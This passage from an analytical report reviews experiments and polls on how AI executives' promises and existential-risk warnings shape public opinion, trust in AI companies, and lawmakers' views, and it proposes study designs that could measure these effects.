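The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. A few would look significant by chance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests.

| Belief | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause an existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured this way | +0.25 |
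| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured this way | +0.12, could be chance |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Present harms would be serious (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

As expected, the headlines strengthened beliefs about catastrophe. The increases were 0.25 and 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of its range. In the third study, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale. The increase there was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after the correction. The size of an effect can therefore depend on the answer options.

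Only one figure in the table gives the critics any support. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the consequences of present harms 0.42 points lower. The third study was larger and didn't replicate this result, so it isn't good evidence of distraction. In the first study, the headlines even increased belief that AI could cause present harms. People in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

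Hoes and Gilardi answer one version of the critics' argument well by showing that readers can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased or false information. But readers who rate the two dangers separately can give both a high score, so the experiments can't rule out that warnings about extinction distract from other dangers in newsrooms and parliaments, where space and time are limited.

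Longer texts about catastrophe can also produce clear changes. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 100 Americans a set of articles on AI's catastrophic risks and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards these people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. How much responsibility they assigned to developers for harm changed little or not at all. The results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about people losing control of AI, the danger such articles usually describe.

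For this part, the researchers had no control group and only compared each person's answers before and after reading, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. In the main experiment, which had proper comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think" and "make decisions", made little or no difference. After a single reading, at least, the substance of a text seems to matter more than such wording, which critics often complain about in company announcements.

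Hou and colleagues applied the reading test to every group, which is fairer than Palm and colleagues' approach. But because some texts were harder than others, they lost 19% of one group and less than 5% of another, so the remaining groups may not be quite comparable.

Warning people about extinction is also a poor way to get them to act, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In a test of messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children mobilised them most and warnings about existential risk least. The paper also notes that the 2023 extinction statement attracted enormous attention, but there was little sign of more public interest in regulation afterwards.

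### When the speaker has a name

Brodeur and colleagues varied the messenger as well as the message. Half of the people who read the positive text about energy saw it attributed to a scientist, and the other half to a journalist. The positive text raised ratings of AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 20.7 when attributed to a journalist. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge.

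Messengers may still matter. Neither the scientist nor the journalist was selling AI, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Many Americans also trust both scientists and journalists on AI safety, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). An AI company differs from both because it profits if people believe its promises.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which people who read that scientists agreed became more supportive of AI for socially useful purposes. Executives sometimes appeal to scientists' authority too, as Altman did in *The Gentle Singularity* by citing what scientists had told him, but such reports don't establish a scientific consensus. The experiments also measured support for socially useful AI, which is different from support for building AGI.

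*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments that compared reading an article about AI with talking to a chatbot. Among 862 readers, an article that stressed progress led to more trust in AI than one that stressed risk. Among 868 people who used the chatbot, stressing progress increased trust only indirectly, by reducing fear. The researchers call the effects modest.

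None of those researchers attributed a message to an AI executive. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested a real statement by Altman but removed his name. They surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes efforts to stop states from regulating AI. In the statement, Altman predicts that faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains in quality of life. Among American voters, 38% agreed, 18% disagreed and 44% did neither.

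That was the most popular of the three favourable statements. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation" divided voters almost evenly, 32% to 31%. More voters agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%) with a call to cut red tape by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Forty-four percent agreed with a passage in which Senator Josh Hawley describes AI as working against "the working man", and 60% agreed with one in which Pope Leo XIV asks AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment.

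The survey suggests that people accept Altman's promises about science more readily than grander claims about AI's place in civilisation. It can't show how many would still agree if they knew who was speaking. The statements also differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. For example, it's easy to agree with the Pope that engineers should have good morals, whatever one thinks of AI.

The best available evidence on messages that name company leaders comes from focus groups that Engagious, a political consultancy, ran in the summer of 2026. Liberals and conservatives turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script in favour of AI safety rules. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious'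 *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

In the second round, in August, the consultants replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture to them now seemed plausible. Engagious concluded that people need a real example of harm before they take such risks seriously.

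This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the consultants also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and no group heard the same warning without the executives' names. Conservatives might have rejected the warning whoever gave it. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the theory that executives frighten the public by warning of disaster. Three of the best-known people in AI didn't persuade conservatives, a large part of the audience, even when they appeared to be speaking against their own interests.

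Engagious also tested an optimistic script about health, food and the economy, but participants didn't believe many of its claims. The consultants described its arguments as weak. They were looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, so they had little reason to make the optimistic script as strong as possible. A speech carefully prepared by Altman's staff might be more convincing.

Without a proper experiment, we can't tell whether a company's name would strengthen or weaken a message. Readers might discount a promise because the speaker profits from it, or trust it more because he has seen the technology. They might take a warning as an admission or as a sales pitch. An essay by Altman could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the 0.40 points measured for an anonymous benefit article.

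A fairly simple experiment would settle this. Researchers would randomise both the content of a message and its source, as Mitts and Raviv set out to do with news about racial bias, jobs and language models in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024). One group would read a promise signed by Altman, and another would read the same promise unsigned. Two more groups would read neutral facts, with and without his name, because seeing his name might affect people's answers even when he makes no claim. Merritt and colleagues showed their control group a video of neutral facts about AI companies, which is close to what these last two groups would need.

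Suppose an unsigned promise raises ratings by 0.40 points, Altman's name cuts that effect in half, and the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.5 points. To detect that reduction reliably, the experiment would need about 1,760 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 7,000 in all. That is about three times as many as Menon and Zhang recruited, but fewer than Battiston and colleagues recruited. A second set of groups, shown a warning instead of the promise, would show whether people treat the two differently.

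### Both sides at once, and a month later

In ordinary life, people see promises and warnings together. Bingaman and colleagues gave one group both of their sentences, in random order. This group's average support for AI was 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.59 among people given only the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those given only the frightening one and 2.50 among those given neither. This would be consistent with the two sentences roughly cancelling out. But the group didn't differ significantly from any of the others, so the result is also compatible with one sentence having a slightly stronger effect.

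Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 4.0 percentage points. This was closer to the pessimistic statement's effect than to the optimistic one's, since the midpoint between them was about 2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap that size from the midpoint about one time in twelve. The politician in the balanced statement also promised both to promote AI and to protect workers from it, which gave people two reasons to want intervention.

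If warnings do have a larger effect than messages about benefits, coverage with more positive than negative articles might still barely change readers' views. CARMA's sample of coverage from the first half of 2026 was 47% positive and 28% negative. If every positive article had the effect Palm and colleagues measured for benefits, and every negative one the effect they measured for risks, the average effect per article would be 0.47 × 0.40 − 0.28 × 0.80, or about −0.04 points. With CARMA's figures for 2025, when 57% of coverage was positive and 13% negative, it would have been +0.12. Real articles vary far too much for these to be estimates, but they show why a count of positive and negative articles can be a poor guide to what readers come to believe.

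People also do less than their survey answers suggest. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose one of three petitions and then sign it on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% picked the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign any petition, even though the balanced statement made them more likely to want government action.

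The experiments provide their weakest evidence on how long the messages' effects last. Participants typically answered questions within minutes of reading, before they had seen anything to contradict the message. Bingaman and colleagues list duration and repetition among the questions for future research, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey couldn't track changes in the same people over time.

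Repeating messages could offset the fading of their effects. If the 0.80-point effect of a risk article halved every week, only 0.05 points would remain after four weeks, too little to matter in an election or show up in a poll. But if the same person read a new article each week and the effects added up, the total just after each article would climb towards 1.6 points, twice the effect of a single article. A company that regularly publishes small promises could in principle change opinion more than one famous essay does. Researchers could test this by sending the same people a message every week for several months, then asking for their views again some time after the messages stopped.

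## Public opinion, trust and what can be traced to company messaging

In most recent American polls, more people are negative than positive about AI. It is much harder to establish how much of this comes from what the companies have told them, because people also hear about layoffs and data centres, and about half use chatbots themselves. Many Americans believe one of the companies' biggest promises, better medicine, but still don't trust the companies.

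### What Americans think, and how pollsters ask

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly selected people. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its randomly selected panel the same question, 3% agreed.

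Answer options affect results even in good surveys. The table shows three of Roser's five surveys and two polls that asked almost the same question as each other. NBC News conducted one, which The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Verasight reported the other in *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026).

| Pollster, 2026 | Sample | Question | Positive | Negative | Middle answer |
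|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 adults | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% | 55% | – |
| NBC News, February–March | 1,000 registered voters | Do the benefits outweigh the costs? | 34% | 57% | – |
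| Verasight, May | 1,000 people | Do you agree that the benefits outweigh the risks? | 35% | 37% | 27% |

In both the NBC and Verasight polls, about a third of people gave the positive answer. The negative share was 20 percentage points lower in Verasight's poll, where people could answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

The same people can sound gloomy or hopeful about AI depending on the question. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin report by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), describes a survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025. In it, 48.6% rated AI highly risky for society and 25.5% rated it highly beneficial. Yet 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse.

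Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which studies AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel. Concern rose steeply with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In Pew's random panel that month, concern barely varied with age, with 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and over more concerned than excited. The questions also differed, but Pew's poll is the better guide to whether young people have turned against AI.

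### Polls taken after the September warnings

Pollsters were asking about AI within days of Amodei's appeal of 12 September 2026 for slower progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults polled between 24 and 28 September said AI was developing too quickly. That poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

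*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February had given much the same answer. The two polls are hard to compare because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while 97% of AP-NORC's picked one of the three speeds. Among people who picked a speed, the share choosing "too quickly" was 75% in February and 66% in September. The polls therefore show either no change or a nine-point fall, depending on whether people who didn't pick a speed are counted, and neither result is reliable evidence of whether the warnings changed opinion.

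Pew's later survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October, is a better guide. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that a larger share than before thought AI was moving too fast. The share who expected AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years also rose sharply, driven by young adults. The September warnings were about hacking and control of AI, so they may have added to the worry about speed but probably didn't cause the new worries about schools.

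Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser interprets this as 73% believing there is such a risk. That is true only in a weak sense, since the question asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and 35% were only "somewhat" concerned. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably give that answer. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm.

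Party differences looked large that month. In a poll of 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties on speed. In June, Pew had found a gap of only seven points on concern. The warnings may have divided the parties, but these polls can't establish that because they asked different questions.

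### Which promises people believe, and when they expect AGI

People accept promises about medicine more readily than any others. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, sociologists at Umeå University, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports their answers to yes-or-no questions about whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes. The researchers also used the answers to five of these questions to sort people into three groups, the two largest of which are shown here.

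| AI will lead to | Everyone | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalents (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 96% | 81% |
| A major rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 21% | 70% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% | 60% | 30% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 14% | 69% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 11% | 65% |
| Computers or robots that do every job as well as people | 28.4% | – | – |

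The ambivalents expected cures almost as often as the optimists did, but most also expected mass unemployment and uncontrollable machines. Promising cures would do little to reassure them, because they already expect cures.

Most Swedish respondents also expected medical breakthroughs without expecting AGI. 82.6% expected the breakthroughs and 28.4% expected AI that can do every job, so at least 54% must have expected the breakthroughs but not the AI. Respondents typically expected the breakthroughs within six to ten years and human-level AI in more than twenty. Amodei argues for the opposite order, in which AI that can do a biologist's whole job arrives first and the cures follow. The survey opened months before he and Altman published their essays, so the essays can't be the main reason people expected the breakthroughs.

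Americans seem much readier to expect AGI, though the definition probably explains a good deal of this. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. Three-quarters thought companies would develop "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected "superhuman" AI. Respondents had just been told that several large companies were working on expert-level AI. They had also been told that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, but few respondents believed it would happen quickly.

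The same survey suggests that modest medical promises persuade more people than extravagant ones. Of those surveyed, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Some respondents may have been reacting to the more powerful technology rather than the promise.

Hoping that AI will find cures is also different from wanting it in the clinic. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing things like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Respondents were split on whether AI would improve patients' health. Executives who promise a cure for cancer are talking about laboratory research, while many people may be thinking of their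 own doctor.

### The public and the experts

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. Pew surveyed 5,410 members of the public and 1,013 AI experts (*Most Americans think AI won't improve their lives, survey says*). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). The public was most hopeful about medical care (44%), compared with 24% for education and 23% for jobs (The Next Web, 2026).

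Public optimism about AI has hardly changed since. In February 2026, 16% of respondents told Pew that AI would be good for society over 20 years, and 40% said it would be bad. Pew published the expert figures in April 2025, so they don't reflect the faster progress and security breaches of 2026.

The gap between experts and the public may reflect different personal stakes in AI, so it does not show that the public is ignorant. About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally. In the February survey, 23% of the public expected a positive effect on their own lives and 31% a negative one. An engineer whose skills are in demand and an accountant who fears for her job could agree on every technical fact about AI and still give Pew opposite answers.

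### Trust in companies, their leaders and AI scientists

About six in ten adults told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. Semafor reports that 27% of respondents in Gallup's May survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but "businesses" includes banks and shops as well as frontier AI companies.

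The harshest figure comes from Anthropic's own survey of 51,993 Americans, in which only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they had built, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). A company has little reason to invent an unflattering result about its own industry. But 71% also wanted AI regulated, which suits Anthropic because it campaigns for regulation, so the exact wording of the questions matters as much as in any advocate's poll. Asked for their three greatest hopes for AI, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer, far more than chose any other option.

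People can believe that AI companies are pursuing medical advances and still suspect their motives. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 71% said AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for scientific and medical advances, 78% said for replacing human workers, and 78% said for giving the companies themselves more power. At least 49% must therefore have thought that the companies wanted both scientific and medical advances and fewer human workers.

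In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 18- to 34-year-olds, more than three-quarters did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% did not trust Altman and Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Amodei is himself responsible for this distrust. She writes that airlines learned it is worse to name a fear about your own product than to say nothing.

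Her theory predicts that Amodei, who warns most, will be trusted least, and he was, by a few points. It also predicts that Zuckerberg, who complains about "doom" in other people's statements, will do much better than Altman, but he did about equally badly. Being less famous may also have hurt Amodei. Only 6% of adults used Claude in February, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, and some people will say they don't trust a man they have barely heard of.

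Distrust extends to AI scientists, most of whom aren't executives. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a panel surveyed from 2023 to 2025. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. AI scientists had the worst overall rating, mainly because of one part of prudence, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology explained much less of people's views about AI scientists than about climate scientists.

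The result on prudence fits the Wisconsin survey, in which 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended consequences. It also suggests that more promises might not raise trust, because describing larger benefits does not address doubts about whether the speaker is being careful.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey, people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing development, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. This is a correlation, and people who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust companies.

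### Why falling approval doesn't prove that promises failed

Executives have promised enormous benefits from AI for years, and Americans like AI less than they did in 2021. But approval has not fallen steadily, which makes it harder to infer, as some people do, that the promises failed or even backfired. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's series. The table combines that series with figures from Gallup (2026) and from Napolitan News Service (2025), which polls 1,000 registered voters at a time.

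| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: AI does more harm than good | Napolitan: AI is good for America, minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | +1 |
| 2024 | 51% | – | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | +20 in July, +1 in December |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | – |

Nearly all of Pew's increase came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new and before Altman and Amodei wrote their optimistic essays. Pew changed the question's introduction after 2021, but the jump came later. In the year after the essays, both Gallup and Napolitan found people more favourable to AI than in 2023. Timing is the only evidence linking the essays to that rise or to the fall that followed.

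Even a steady fall would prove little. Napolitan's "good for America" figure dropped by seven points in the second half of 2025, from 48% to 41%. These invented figures show three ways it could have happened, in percentage points:

| Cause | Promises helped | Promises did nothing | Promises backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises | +4 | 0 | −5 |
| Job fears | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Data centres and electricity bills | −3 | −2 | −1 |
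| Incidents and warnings | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Personal use | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **−7** | **−7** |

Polls measure only what is in the bottom row. Choosing between the columns would require knowing how opinion would have changed without the companies' promises.

Public opinion can also influence what companies say. In 2026, as opinion soured, Altman and his policy chief both called for more talk of AI's benefits. If companies promise more whenever the public turns against them, promises and bad polls will appear together even if the promises improve opinion.

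### The rival causes

Job fears have the best evidence. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, by Pew's figures. The age groups whose job fears grew most also became more concerned about AI in general:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
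| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance about one time in 24. But each figure has a sampling error of several points, and people who become more negative about AI for some other reason may start to predict job losses too.

Job fears aren't fully separate from company messaging either, since Amodei has repeatedly warned about office jobs. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* describes such warnings as good for fundraising but "a scary pitch to consumers". If a graduate fears for her career because of what Amodei said, a company's warning, rather than its promises, changed her opinion.

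Data centres worry people for more immediate reasons. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, but respondents could select any number of 20 harms, so the figures are hard to compare. In some polls, people view AI's effect on privacy even more negatively than its effect on jobs. Balara reports in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) that 63% of voters told Fox News in April that AI hurts privacy and 13% that it helps, compared with 56% and 21% for jobs.

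Incidents can't explain much of what pollsters measured before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, but they could explain part of the October increase that Park reports.

Personal use of AI grew while public opinion of it worsened. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question changed in between. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), use also rose as views worsened. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Many users distinguish a chatbot's usefulness to them from its effects on everyone else. Thirty percent of adults said chatbots help their own productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it.

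Opinion has also moved differently across countries, though executives' essays are available everywhere. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In Australia, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Local news and local jobs must account for some of that difference.

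### How many people heard the statements

In June 2025, 95% of 5,023 American adults told Pew that they had heard at least a little about AI, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. This does not show that they had heard any particular forecast by Altman or Amodei.

Readership figures suggest that few people read the essays directly. Even if all of the nearly 600,000 readers of *The Gentle Singularity* were American, they would be only about 0.2% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The increase in concern that Pew measured between 2022 and 2023 was equivalent to 14% of adults, or some 38 million people. An essay could contribute to a change of that size only if journalists, podcasters and friends passed it on.

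Most people get their information about AI from such intermediaries. In the Bryson Gillette survey, the leading sources were social media, traditional news and science communicators. The minority who wanted AI development to continue as it is were more likely than others to get information from AI companies. The companies may have persuaded them, or they may have followed the companies because they already liked AI.

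Most people can miss even dramatic news. In Engagious's focus groups, for example, most participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face breach. But 71% of respondents told CBS that companies want scientific and medical advances, so they had picked up the gist of the companies' promises somewhere, unless the question itself suggested the answer.

### Lawmakers as an audience

Legislators hear company statements in testimony and private meetings, and also through worried voters. The companies' warnings have annoyed some people in Washington who want AI to grow faster. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that the chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios. Senator Josh Hawley, from the same party, has attacked AI itself, so there is no obvious message that would please both men.

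Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI, while 21% preferred the ban. Legislators for and against banning local data centres can both cite accurate figures from the same survey, because 57% supported a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

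Some of the figures that reach legislators are less informative than they look. The institute also asked people whether they agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Because the question combined two claims, the 84% who agreed may have been endorsing only one of them.

In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Politicians in both parties therefore have a reason to criticise AI companies, regardless of what the companies say.

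Researchers could test whether testimony changes legislators' minds by comparing committee members' votes and public statements before and after a hearing with those of similar members who didn't attend. The comparison would be imperfect because members choose their committees, but it would be better than counting hostile remarks at the hearing, where legislators are also performing for voters.

### Studies that could isolate an effect

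Suppose a panel study had interviewed the same people in August and October 2026, and asked them in October whether they had heard Amodei's appeal for slower progress. Suppose also that the share positive about AI fell seven points, from 40% to 33%, among those who had heard it, and three points, from 30% to 27%, among those who hadn't. Hearing the appeal might explain the four-point difference.

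"Might" is necessary because people who follow Amodei also hear more of other news, including the breach he was responding to. The researchers should also ask about the breach, and compare people who had heard of both with people who had heard only of the breach. They should also check whether the two groups' opinions were moving in parallel before September. If they weren't, the four points could be part of an older trend.

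Alternatively, they could use a survey already under way when an executive makes a surprise announcement, and compare people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. This leaves less time for other news to affect the answers, but it requires many interviews. To detect a five-point change reliably, a perfect random sample would need about 1,570 people on each side. Real samples are less precise because pollsters have to weight them. AP-NORC's margin of error, for example, was 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a perfect sample of the same size. With that loss of precision, the survey would need about 2,900 people on each side. A panel could detect the same change with about 900 people in total, if their answers in the two interviews had a correlation of 0.7.

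The strongest design would use the companies' own advertising. A company could run an optimistic advertisement in a randomly chosen half of the country's local television markets, then survey people in all of them a month later. If 40% of people in the chosen markets saw it and it made them three points more favourable, the average there would rise by 1.2 points. Detecting that rise would take about 51,000 respondents in each half, or somewhat more, since neighbours tend to think alike. Anthropic has already surveyed about half the combined total.
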